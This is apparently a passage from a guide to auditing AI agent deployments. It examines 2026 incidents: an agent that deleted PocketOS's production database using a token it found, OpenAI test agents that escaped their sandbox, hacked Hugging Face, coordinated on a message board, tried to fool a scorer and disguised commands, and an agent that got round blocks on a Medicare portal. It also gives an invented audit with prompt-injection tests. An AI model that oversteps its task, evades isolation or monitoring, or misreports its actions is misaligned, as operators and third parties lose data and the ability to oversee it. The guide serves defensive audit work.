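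Other mechanisms need their own tests. To test a delayed effect, the auditor can have the agent schedule a harmless job that contacts the outside address the next day, then ask the responder which request created the job. To simulate an accident, the auditor can have the agent delete a disposable database that the monitoring system treats as important.

Sometimes an agent causes harm by skipping a step, such as making a backup before a change. Shah and Kathrotia cite a safety benchmark for coding agents in which such omissions outnumbered forbidden actions. On coding and terminal tasks, off-the-shelf models detected at most 49% of the violations. The auditor can have the agent skip a required step and see whether anyone notices.

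The auditor should arrange for one log collector to stop for an hour. If nobody notices, the organisation could also miss an attacker or a software fault stopping the same log, and mistake the missing records for a lack of activity.

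## What incident reports can show

Auditors choose which attacks and alerts to test, so an unplanned incident involving real credentials and real data can reveal problems they missed, such as a protection that people trusted but that never worked. Three incidents from 2026 have public accounts detailed enough to examine which threats were reachable, which were detected, and which mitigations were in place. None of the three is reported to have involved an attacker. In each, an agent was working on a task its operator had assigned.

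### PocketOS: a token with more power than its owner knew

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. The founder, Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The hosting company, Railway, later published its own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

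According to Crane, the agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume on Railway. It searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then used a shell command to send a request directly to Railway's API to delete the volume, which held the production data.

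Crane stresses that the agent was operating under written safety rules and afterwards listed the ones it had broken. The rule he quotes forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" and, read literally, does not cover a request to delete a Railway volume. Better wording might have helped, but nothing would have enforced the rule, and Crane himself calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing". The agent's "confession" is also weak evidence of why it acted, because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to a question and may have produced a plausible story.

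The two accounts disagree about whether the token could have been restricted. Crane, who had created it to add and remove web domains, writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway does offer tokens limited to one workspace, or to one project and environment. This one had access to the whole Railway account because the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Crane was therefore wrong about environments and resources, but he seems to be right about operations, since Abdelwahab lists no way to restrict them apart from the permissions that users grant to third-party apps. A narrower token for managing production domains might still have been able to delete production volumes.

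Railway did have a safeguard against hasty deletions, but only in its dashboard, where anyone who deleted a volume had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used the API, which deleted volumes immediately. Crane reports that Railway's chief executive told him the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", so even the vendor was relying on an assumed mitigation. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

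Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, arguing that its fixed set of tools makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue". That can apply only to calls that go through the server. PocketOS's agent had a shell and a token on disk, so it could have bypassed the server.

| Protection | What people relied on | What was in place |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | The agent would not take destructive actions | An instruction about git commands |
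| Token | It could only manage domains | Access to the whole account |
| Delay before deletion | Railway's deletions could be undone | A 48-hour delay in the dashboard, none in the API |
| Backups | They would survive the loss of the volume | The visible backups disappeared with it. Railway had off-site copies. |

Secondary reports conflict about the backups because Crane wrote before the recovery. He believed that the volume's backups had been deleted too, and he restored a three-month-old copy. His customers spent that Saturday without recent bookings, and he helped them rebuild the records from payments, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab explains that the API call made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters. Railway recovered all the data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a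 machine-written entry in an incident register, still records "significant data loss". But *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway both confirm the recovery.

The off-site copies were a real mitigation, but more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway could not tell Crane whether they would work. They may not help with other kinds of deletion. In the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted a group of tables inside a working database asked for the same recovery. A reply called the two cases "very different scenarios" because Railway's safeguard covers the deletion of a whole volume. An auditor should therefore test a restore for each way the agent could destroy data.

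Detection made little difference to the deletion itself. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the deletion took nine seconds. An audit beforehand would have had a better chance of preventing it. The auditor could have searched the files the agent could read, found the token, and tried it on a disposable volume.

Nine months earlier, in July 2025, Replit's coding agent had ignored a similar instruction. The investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with it and had told it to change nothing during a code freeze, but it deleted his production database. The freeze existed only as an instruction. Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones, which protects the data whether or not the agent follows instructions. Features that vendors sell as controls can also fail. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO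 NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the order, then ran more commands. A Cursor employee attributed this to a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to restrict the agent to reading.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face: alerts that did not stop the run

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. The test ran agents in sandboxes that should have kept them off the open internet, but agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that these agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and some on GPT-5.6 Sol.

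OpenAI had left its production safeguards out of the test environment so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The agents ran without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, the system prompts with instructions to stay within bounds, and auto-review, in which a second model checks risky tool calls. Isolation and monitoring were therefore the main safeguards left. An audit of OpenAI's products would not have revealed this gap, because the products had the missing protections.

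The monitoring produced several signals before anyone stopped the agents:

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the board or its significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board. On-call staff advised that the run need not stop. |
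| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a shared server that the agents had overloaded | Responders found that agents had taken control of the server. They took it offline, revoked credentials and fixed the flaws they had found. |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of the server's credentials | OpenAI began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |

On 27 June the detector worked and the responders correctly identified the source. The failure was in the decision that followed, so a better detector would have made no difference. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a page about an agent's behaviour is a false alarm. An auditor can ask any organisation for its equivalent rule and for the name of the person on duty who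 is authorised to stop a run.

The response of 5 July was much stronger, but agents were back on the internet a few minutes after midnight on 8 July (UTC), after OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses had failed after the repair, but even if the attempts were independent, three failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%. OpenAI lists the fixes but does not describe any test, before the restart, of whether agents could still reach the internet. Auditors should treat a control that was fixed after an incident as untested until someone has attacked it again.

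The alert on 19 July came almost eight days after the agents first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers, and it concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems that OpenAI describes as separate from the chain of events at Hugging Face. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. None of these actions led OpenAI to discover the intrusion. When Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

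The hours after an alert also matter. Between the alert on 19 July and the first steps to stop the runs, agents read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool, which might have helped the agents interfere with the monitoring.

| Protection | What OpenAI relied on | What was in place |
|---|---|---|
| Production safeguards | They make the released products safe | Absent from the test environment |
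| Isolation from the internet | Agents could reach only approved services | Agents had got round it by late May and did so again on 8 July |
| Separation between agents | Each agent would work alone | A shared server on which agents could leave messages |
| Response to alerts | Staff would recognise a serious case | No fixed rule for stopping a run |

The incident also supports using blocked tasks to test for overstepping. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

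### Would the production safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI claims that its production guardrails "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe". The evidence differs for each safeguard:

- **Classifiers.** OpenAI found that they would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym. But the assigned task was itself hacking, so they would presumably also have flagged agents that never left the sandbox. They might well have prevented the incident by blocking the whole evaluation. That does not establish that they could tell an attack on Hugging Face from the exercise.
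- **System prompt and harness.** In preliminary experiments, the production versions could cut agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure more than 100-fold. That is a large effect, but it is prevention and not detection, and a system prompt is an instruction. About 700 agents took part in the attack. If the reduction had applied evenly, around 7 would still have done so, although such a small group might never have got as far.
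- **Auto-review.** OpenAI ran it on recordings from the incident, and it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This is the most direct evidence of the three. But OpenAI does not give the number of runs or the rate of false alarms, and even a correct flag might not have stopped the agents, as on 27 June.

OpenAI also states that a newer monitor, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that, for its review of past runs, the company used hindsight to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. If the deployed monitor includes those improvements, OpenAI has tested it on the case it was tuned to catch, and a different incident would be a fairer test.

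The production safeguards would plausibly have flagged something, but it is much less certain that anyone would have acted in time. An auditor assessing the test environment as it stood in July would record all of these safeguards as absent.

### How far outsiders could check

OpenAI let three researchers from the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research study the incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe spending six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Because there was so much material, they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though they say the agents were often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from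 their report.

Their work focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's own investigation. They did not see the technical report before publication or check its claims. The account of the decision on 27 June and the repairs of 5 July therefore depends on OpenAI's own statements, which have some credibility because much of the account is an admission.

OpenAI's technical report describes agents that went looking for solutions to cheat with. But an outside review by Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers before the attack, and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

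The researchers also found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had made it appear that it ran one command when it had run another, although always on a small scale. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its monitors see. Both statements could be true if the logs accurately recorded a misleading command. An investigator would then need kernel records to find out what ran.

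Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omits the prompt given to the agents and contains no code. Hugging Face's report on the same attack includes code and evidence from its systems. Readers can therefore check more of the account from Hugging Face, the victim, than of the one from OpenAI, which ran the agents.

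### The Medicare portal: a bypassed control or an absent one

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where the Australian public can generate reports on the subject. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and retrieved both public and non-public data. In September, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described an agent that had found a way around blocks after they repeatedly stopped its requests, but he did not explain what the blocks were.

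Archived copies of the site suggest that the agent may have simply gone where the site directed it, without hacking it. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found that an upgrade in March 2025 had added a login page but also switched on guest access, which signed in any visitor automatically. The site's code sent users of the statistics service to an address that required no password.

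Emails that the government later released make that version look incomplete. OpenAI had told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, that its model found "a way to make the server carry out instructions" through the public interface and created a small test file on the server. The agency then confirmed that a vulnerability existed. Open guest access explains why the model needed no password, but not why a guest could make the server carry out instructions. Martin had suggested that the files were charts, which the site creates routinely, but OpenAI's mention of a test file makes that less likely.

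| Protection | What officials described or the site suggested | What public evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Login | A login page from March 2025 | Guest access that let anyone in |
| Blocks on non-public files | They refused the agent until it found a way around them | Nothing that identifies the blocks |
| Limits on the public interface | Visitors could only generate reports | A vulnerability that the agency confirmed |
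| Detection | Not described | An email from OpenAI 83 days later |

Martin also cites the research group Transluce, which linked the same groups of agents to real attack techniques used against other websites in May and June. That link makes a bypass more believable, but it is not evidence about the Medicare portal.

The agent's requests and the server's replies, in order, would probably show whether the agent bypassed a control. If the server refused a request and the agent kept altering it until it got through, the agent bypassed a control and overstepped its task. If its first request to the guest address succeeded, there was no login control to bypass. The answer determines whether to repair an existing control or build a missing one. By late September neither OpenAI nor the government had published the agent's logs, and the documents released in November are emails and text messages.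 Whether the agent accessed credentials is also in dispute, since the headline of iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* contradicts OpenAI's email, which reported no evidence that it had.

The record of detection is clearer. OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of past runs. Its records therefore contained the evidence all along, but for weeks nobody looked for it. OpenAI then waited another 29 days before it emailed Services Australia. The message went to an inbox for tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. Nothing in the released timeline suggests that the agency had detected the agent on its own. An auditor can easily test how quickly an organisation responds to such a warning by sending a report to its public security address and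 timing the reply.

### Incidents that nobody reports

Real use can reveal failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not caught, and the company paused access to it. OpenAI noticed the problem and chose to publish it, which many organisations would not do.

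The number of public incidents partly depends on how hard organisations look for them. OpenAI found the Medicare case only by going back through old runs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. A company with no reported incidents may therefore have either good controls or poor logs.

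Near misses are even harder to see. If PocketOS's token had worked only for domains, the agent would have sent the same request, Railway would have refused it, and Crane might never have known. Published incidents therefore show that a protection can fail, but not how often, because nobody counts the times it worked.

Hindsight makes the missing control look more obvious than it was. After the deletion, Crane could see that one token mattered, but an auditor a week earlier might have faced dozens of tokens and had no reason to start with that one. A fairer test of an audit method is to give the auditor a description of the deployment from the day before the deletion, without the outcome. The method would probably have helped if the token appears among ten findings, but if there are 300, the organisation might not have reached it in time.

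These accounts also come from interested parties. Crane had contacted lawyers and blamed two vendors, Railway was promoting safer ways to use its product, and OpenAI was explaining an attack by its own models.

An organisation can get better evidence from its own near misses than from other companies' serious incidents. Its logs may already contain refused calls, halted runs and actions that a reviewer rejected, along with the ordinary activity needed to calculate how often these occur. The auditor can ask to see the last ten near misses and ask what changed after each one.

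## From answers to audit findings: a worked example

The answers to the three questions describe where a deployment stands on each threat. To get a gap fixed, the auditor also has to explain what should be true, what is true, why the two differ and what to change. Government auditors have a standard form for this, called a finding.

### The form of a finding

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, publishes auditing standards known as the Yellow Book. The current edition, *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (GAO, 2024), applies to performance audits that begin on or after 15 December 2025. These audits examine how well a programme works, rather than whether its accounts are right.

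GAO's *Conducting the Engagement*, a part of the Yellow Book, treats a weakness in a control as a type of finding and requires the auditor to develop four elements. The wording for three of them below follows Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings*, a course text for government auditors:

- Criteria: what the organisation requires, wants or could achieve
- Condition: the situation that exists
- Cause: the reason the condition falls short of the criteria
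- Effect: the actual or potential consequences

A recommendation then addresses the cause. Suppose an agent leaked a customer's record after reading a hidden instruction. If the auditor names the instruction as the cause, the organisation will probably buy a better filter. If the auditor instead attributes the leak to an account that can read every record, the organisation can restrict that account's access, which also limits accidents.

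Much like the PCAOB, GAO separates faults in a control's design from faults in its implementation and operation. A control with a faulty design cannot operate effectively, so an auditor who finds a design fault can report it without testing the control in operation.

An agent audit also needs entries for the evidence, its date and the configuration it applies to. The evidence entry should record whether a model took part in the test or a script issued the calls, because only results from tests with a model go out of date when the model changes.

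A field for uncertainty is also useful. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (Calboreanu, 2026) includes one in a template for findings about the written instructions of a seven-agent system.

### An invented deployment

The following deployment and its test results are invented. An online shop with 80,000 customers uses an agent to answer about 400 support emails a day. The harness gives the model six tools: read an email, delete emails, send a reply, search the customer database, issue a refund, and save a note to memory. The model has no shell. The search tool comes from an open-source MCP server run by a hosting contractor. The server installs its newest version whenever it restarts, and its database account can read every customer's record but cannot change anything. A payment service sends refunds back to the card that paid and caps the agent's refunds at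 $5,000 a day. The harness loads a customer's notes the next time that customer writes. The agent sends replies without approval, but a person must approve any deletion of more than 20 emails at once.

From 9 to 13 November 2026, the auditor tests a copy of this deployment filled with fake customers. The table gives the answers for six threats and the conclusions that follow from the earlier decision table.

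| Threat | Reachability | Mitigation | Signal | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in an email make the agent send out another customer's data | Reachable | Assumed: a rule in the system prompt | Collected, but no alert | Most serious finding |
| The agent issues excessive refunds | Reachable | Deployed but untested: the daily cap | Acted on: staff stopped the agent 35 minutes after an alert | Finding: test the cap |
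| A false note in memory changes later decisions | Reachable | Effective: a filter refused all 60 hostile test notes | None: refused notes leave no trace | Finding: mitigated but unseen |
| A hostile update to the search server copies the customer database to an outsider | Unknown: the contractor has not supplied the server's network rules | Unknown | Unknown | Finding: evidence missing |
| The agent deletes emails that the shop needs | Reachable | Effective: staff restored every deleted test email | Acted on: staff noticed after 12 minutes | No finding. Next test in May 2027. |
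| A sub-agent misuses access that the main agent gave it | Unreachable: there are no sub-agents and no tool can start one | Not needed | Not needed | No finding |

For the sub-agent threat, the auditor listed the tools of the running harness and confirmed in its code that this version has no function for starting another agent. If the function had existed but a setting had disabled it, the answer would have been "unreachable only because of one setting".

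The deletion test used a script that removed 200 emails in batches of 20, so it never triggered the approval step. The auditor therefore gives the approval step no credit and bases the "effective" rating on the restore, which recovered all 200 emails.

Excessive refunds could come from any of the three sources of harm. A customer might plant instructions in a complaint, the agent might misread a product recall and refund every buyer, or it might find that a refund is the quickest way to close a difficult case. If the daily cap works, it limits the loss in all three cases.

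The row for the search server covers only one mechanism, theft of the database. A compromised server could also put hostile instructions in its search results, and that mechanism would need its own row in a full audit.

Public guides can supply a first draft of the criteria. OpenAI's guide lists a condition to validate for each of eight classes of failure. For prompt injection, the condition is that untrusted content "cannot authorize sensitive actions". This is too general to test, so the auditor narrows it for this shop to "no email can make the agent reveal another customer's record".

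### Two findings in full

**Finding A: an email can extract other customers' data**

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criteria | The shop's privacy policy allows the agent to disclose a customer's data only to that customer. |
| Condition | In 7 of 20 test attacks, the agent sent one fake customer's address and order history to another. No alert followed. |
| Cause | The search server returns any record the agent asks for. Only a sentence in the system prompt limits the agent to the sender's own account. |
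| Effect | Anyone who can email the shop could obtain the records of any of its 80,000 customers. The shop cannot take back data once the agent has sent it. |
| Recommendation | Make the search server return only the record of the customer whose email the agent is answering. The mail system, and not the model, should tell the server who that customer is. Send an alert when the server refuses a search. |
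| Evidence | 20 emails with hidden instructions, sent through the normal harness with the model running. 5 scripted searches for an unrelated customer, all successful. Harness and mail logs. |
| Date | 10 November 2026 |
| Configuration | Versions of the model, harness and search server, with the tool list, system prompt and database permissions, saved with the audit files |

If each email has a 7 in 20 chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends ten such emails has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The five scripted searches are more important evidence, because even if a new model resisted all 20 emails, the server would still return any record to the next attack that worked.

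The shop might prefer that a person approve each reply. OpenAI discusses a similar agent that summarises customer cases and drafts responses, and points out that approval limits what the agent sends but does not undo its reading of sensitive records. In this shop, the approver would also have to notice the wrong customer's data in one of 400 replies a day. Restricting the search is the stronger fix because the agent never receives other customers' data.

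**Finding B: nobody has tested the refund cap**

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criteria | The shop's finance policy limits the agent's refunds to $5,000 a day. |
| Condition | The cap is switched on and every refund passes through the payment service that applies it. Neither the shop nor the service has a record of the cap refusing a refund. |
| Cause | The shop's release checklist asks whether the cap is configured, but not whether it works. |
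| Effect | If the cap fails, the shop could lose about $32,000 before staff stop the agent. |
| Recommendation | Test the cap in the live payment service, and add the test to the release checklist. |
| Evidence | The payment service's settings, a trace of the route that refunds take, and a timed drill of the refund alert. No model took part. |
| Date | 11 November 2026 |
| Configuration | The payment service's settings and the permissions of the agent's payment credential, saved with the audit files |

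The auditor could not test the cap on the copy because the payment service's test mode does not apply caps. This justifies the gap but does not change the answer.

The $32,000 is the sum of the refunds issued before and after the alert. The finance team receives an alert when the day's refunds pass $4,000, and in the drill it took 35 minutes to stop the agent. The agent can issue about 10 refunds a minute and the average order is $80, so it could refund another 35 × 10 × $80 = $28,000 after the alert. A working cap would limit the total to $5,000.

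Finding B reports a potential effect, since nobody has lost any money. An auditor should say so, because a manager who later learns that the $32,000 was hypothetical may discount the other findings too.

### Ranking the findings

GAO asks auditors to judge the significance of a weakness by the magnitude of its impact, its likelihood and its nature, including whether it arises from fraud. OpenAI recommends basing an incident's severity on the effective blast radius and the completed effect, meaning what changed, what is still active and whether other deployments may be exposed. The data leak ranks first under both approaches.

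| Rank | Finding | Reason for the rank | Test that would close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data leak by email | Irreversible, affects every customer, and the auditor did it with ordinary emails | Scripted searches for another customer all fail and raise an alert, the 20 emails and new variants leak nothing, and ordinary questions still get answers |
| 2 | Missing evidence about the search server | Could expose the whole database at once, but nobody knows how likely that is | The contractor supplies the network rules, and a test upload from the server to the auditor's address fails |
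| 3 | Untested refund cap | Loss of about $32,000 at worst, and staff have shown that they can stop the agent | With the cap lowered to $10, two simultaneous refunds of $6 result in exactly one payment |
| 4 | Unseen attacks on memory | The filter has passed its test, and the refund cap should limit the damage if it fails | A forbidden test note leads to an alert, and somebody responds to it |

The test for the data leak should include an email that forges a customer's address and asks for the reply to go to a different one. The mail system would identify the sender as the real customer, so the restricted search would return that customer's record and the agent could send it to the attacker. The recommendation in Finding A does not cover this attack. If the attack succeeds, the shop should also restrict the reply tool to the address on file.

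The refund cap test sends the two requests at the same time because a payment service might check the day's total before recording either refund, and so allow both. The auditor uses their own orders and confirms afterwards that the cap is back at $5,000.

The auditor first sends a request from the same container to a destination the rules allow, as a positive control for the search server.

The shop should do the two quick jobs immediately, regardless of rank. Asking the contractor for the network rules takes one email, and the refund test takes ten minutes. The change to the search server could take weeks. Until the shop has made that repair, it can take the search tool away from the agent and have staff look up orders.

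GAO has auditors evaluate weaknesses both individually and together, and two of these findings are connected. A false note in memory that a manager has approved refunds for a customer might lead the agent to refund that customer in every later session, and the daily cap would be the main limit on the loss. If the cap fails its test, the memory finding should be ranked higher.

The finding stays open despite the memory filter's clean record on 60 notes, because the shop would still not notice an attacker who kept trying.

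Auditors sometimes leave minor findings out of the main report so that readers focus on the serious ones. An older edition of GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* has them report such findings to the organisation separately, preferably in writing. That would be a reasonable way to handle the memory finding here, as long as someone is still responsible for closing it.

### How far raters agree on severity

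Two competent auditors could rank these findings differently. Calboreanu's study gives a rough measure of this problem. It examined a system of seven agents that processed a company's work tickets, with 7,152 lines of written instructions. Calboreanu used Claude to check the instructions for inconsistencies, then sorted the 51 defects it found into seven categories and three severity levels. Defects that could make the system fail silently were high, those that would mislead an operator were medium, and cosmetic ones were low.

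Four language models from different companies then reclassified 18 of the defects from their descriptions, without seeing the original labels. Their most common answer for each defect served as the second rater's label.

| | Same label | Kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 15 of 18 | 0.80 | 0.56 to 1.00 |
| Severity | 13 of 18 | 0.46 | 0.01 to 0.81 |

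The difference in kappa makes severity look much less reliable, but the raters agreed on only two fewer defects. Kappa is calculated as

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Severity had only three levels, and Calboreanu had rated 32 of the 51 defects medium, so two raters would often agree by chance. The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 49% for severity and 16% for category. If chance agreement on severity had also been 16%, 13 matches out of 18 would have given a kappa of about 0.67. The two intervals also overlap, and the second rater was a set of models rather than a person. The study is therefore weak evidence that people agree less on severity than on category, although they probably do, since rating severity requires guessing about consequences.

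The calculation also counts a disagreement between medium and high as heavily as one between low and high. In an audit, confusing neighbouring levels usually matters less, because the organisation will repair the problem at either level.

Calboreanu's remedy is to add a count that doesn't depend on judgment, such as the number of pairs of files that contradict each other. An agent audit can likewise record facts about each finding: how many records or how much money the agent can reach, whether anyone can undo the harm, who can trigger it, how often the test attack worked, and how long staff took to stop it. Two raters can still weigh these facts differently, but the reader will know what they disagreed about.

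In the invented shop, one rater might rate the search server finding high because the whole database is at risk, while another might rate it low because nothing suggests a compromise. They agree about the possible damage but are guessing about the likelihood. Getting the network rules would do more to settle the disagreement than further discussion.

### Closing a finding

A finding should close when somebody has run its test and saved the result. Teams often close a ticket when a developer finishes the repair, but closing it then would leave the shop with another deployed but untested mitigation.

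Repairs can also break something else. In Calboreanu's study, removing an outdated setting from one agent's instructions made an entry in the change history wrong, and only the next round of checking found the error. So after the shop restricts its search server, the auditor should repeat the tests of everything else that uses the server, including ordinary customer requests.

Calboreanu repeated the cycle of checking and repairing nine times, finding 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 defects. Stopping after the fourth round, when the number fell to 2, would have missed 14 more. One of those was a serious defect, found in the eighth round, in which one agent wrote a value under the name `priority_score` while the next agent looked for `fix_priority`. The second agent would probably have sorted its work on an empty field without reporting an error.

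The later rounds compared more files at a time than the early ones, so better checking, as well as repetition, helped find the extra defects. A thorough first round might have found most of them. Calboreanu stopped after one clean round but recommends two in a row, because a language model can miss a defect in one run and find it in the next.

Auditors who use models to search for gaps should also consider models from more than one vendor. Calboreanu planted five defects in 114 lines of instructions and had four models, each from a different company, search for them three times. Grok missed an outdated reference in all three runs, so repeating the search with Grok alone would not have helped. In one run, Claude missed a mismatch between two agents. Together, the four models found all five defects, though this was a much easier search than a real audit.

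### Changes that reopen an answer

Each answer applies only to the configuration in its record. OpenAI advises organisations to review an agent again when it gains new tools, data access, autonomy or execution environments. A new model isn't on that list, but it should also prompt a review because an upgrade can bring new weaknesses.

| Change | Example in the shop | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
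| New or updated tool | The harness gains a tool that starts sub-agents | The sub-agent threat, and every harmful operation that a sub-agent could reach |
| New model | The vendor retires the current version | The 20 email attacks. Results from scripted calls still hold. |
| New credential or wider permissions | The search server's account gains the right to edit records | Destructive errors, because the restore test covered only emails |
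| New permission mode | The agent may delete any number of emails without approval | The restore, because the test used batches of 20 and not the whole mailbox |
| New source of content | The agent begins to read product reviews | Data leaks and false notes, because strangers have another way in |
| New execution environment | The contractor moves the search server to another host | The server's network rules |

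The organisation cannot rely on people to remember this table. A script can compare the running configuration with the saved one every day and mark any answers affected by a change as out of date. In the shop, it would compare the tool list, the model version, each account's permissions and the approval settings.

The script will miss some changes. A vendor can alter a hosted model without changing its name, and the contractor's search server could download a new version overnight. The shop can pin the server to one version, but it may have no control over the model. Each answer therefore also needs an expiry date, set sooner for the threats that would do the most harm.

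When a change reopens an answer but affects only a minor threat, as new wording for greetings might, the shop can keep the agent running while it repeats the test. But OpenAI advises that security teams understand and approve any additional authority before the agent receives it, so the shop should test a new refund tool before giving the agent access to it.

### Does a completed checklist give false assurance?

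Critics of checklists argue that completing one can leave an organisation worse off than having no audit, because managers stop looking for problems. The list may omit the threat that eventually causes harm, and staff may learn to produce the documents an auditor wants instead of improving the controls.

Much of this criticism is correct. A clean result in Calboreanu's study showed only that the instructions were consistent with each other, not that they were right, as Calboreanu warns. A careful audit can also cover the wrong system, as an audit of OpenAI's products would have done before the Hugging Face incident.

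Overall scores make the problem worse. In the invented shop, four of the six threats are unreachable or have a mitigation in place, so a dashboard might show the shop as 67% covered. If the contractor then supplied good evidence about the search server, the score would rise to 83%, even though anyone with an email account could still obtain customers' records. An audit report should list the worst open finding first and leave out an overall percentage.

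Answering the three questions takes evidence that a tick cannot provide, which is the best reply to the critics. An answer of "effective" requires a test record, "unreachable" requires a named missing step, and a blank counts as a gap. An organisation can still falsify these records or run weak tests, but a second auditor can discover this by repeating the tests. Audits can also uncover problems that attacks do not reveal, such as the outdated policy in the credit system that Guda and colleagues describe.

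The organisation can test the audit by planting faults. Before the audit, someone outside the audit team adds five faults to the copy, such as an overly broad token and an alert that goes to an unread inbox. Suppose the auditor finds four of the five, along with four real gaps. If real gaps are as easy to find as planted ones, the auditor finds about 80% of them. The shop would then have about 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 real gaps, and the auditor would have missed about one.

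That estimate is very rough because it rests on only five planted faults. The true detection rate could be between about 28% and over 99%, so the auditor may have missed anywhere from no gaps to about ten. Planted faults also tend to resemble known ones. Even so, they can reveal a clear failure that would otherwise go unnoticed, such as an audit that finds only one of the five.

Planting faults doesn't help with a threat that nobody has thought of. The auditor can reduce the risk of missing one by tracing paths through the deployment as well as reading threat catalogues. The report should also list the parts of the system that the audit did not examine, so that managers are less likely to be falsely reassured.

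### Who asks for these audits

The most prominent commitment comes from the companies that build the models. In September 2026, six of them signed an accord with President Trump, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord originally had no dates. According to a Reuters report from December, The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have now agreed to a timetable:

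| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting technical safety controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work. Basu (2026) sums up the accord's terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

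An audit finding needs criteria, but the companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Unless the companies agree on standards early, the first auditors will have to choose their own criteria or use whatever each company already has, and their results will be hard to compare. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised a similar objection to OpenAI's proposal for a federal AI law, which includes third-party audits. It said the listed obligations have to be met in sequence and depend on prerequisites that the proposal doesn't state.

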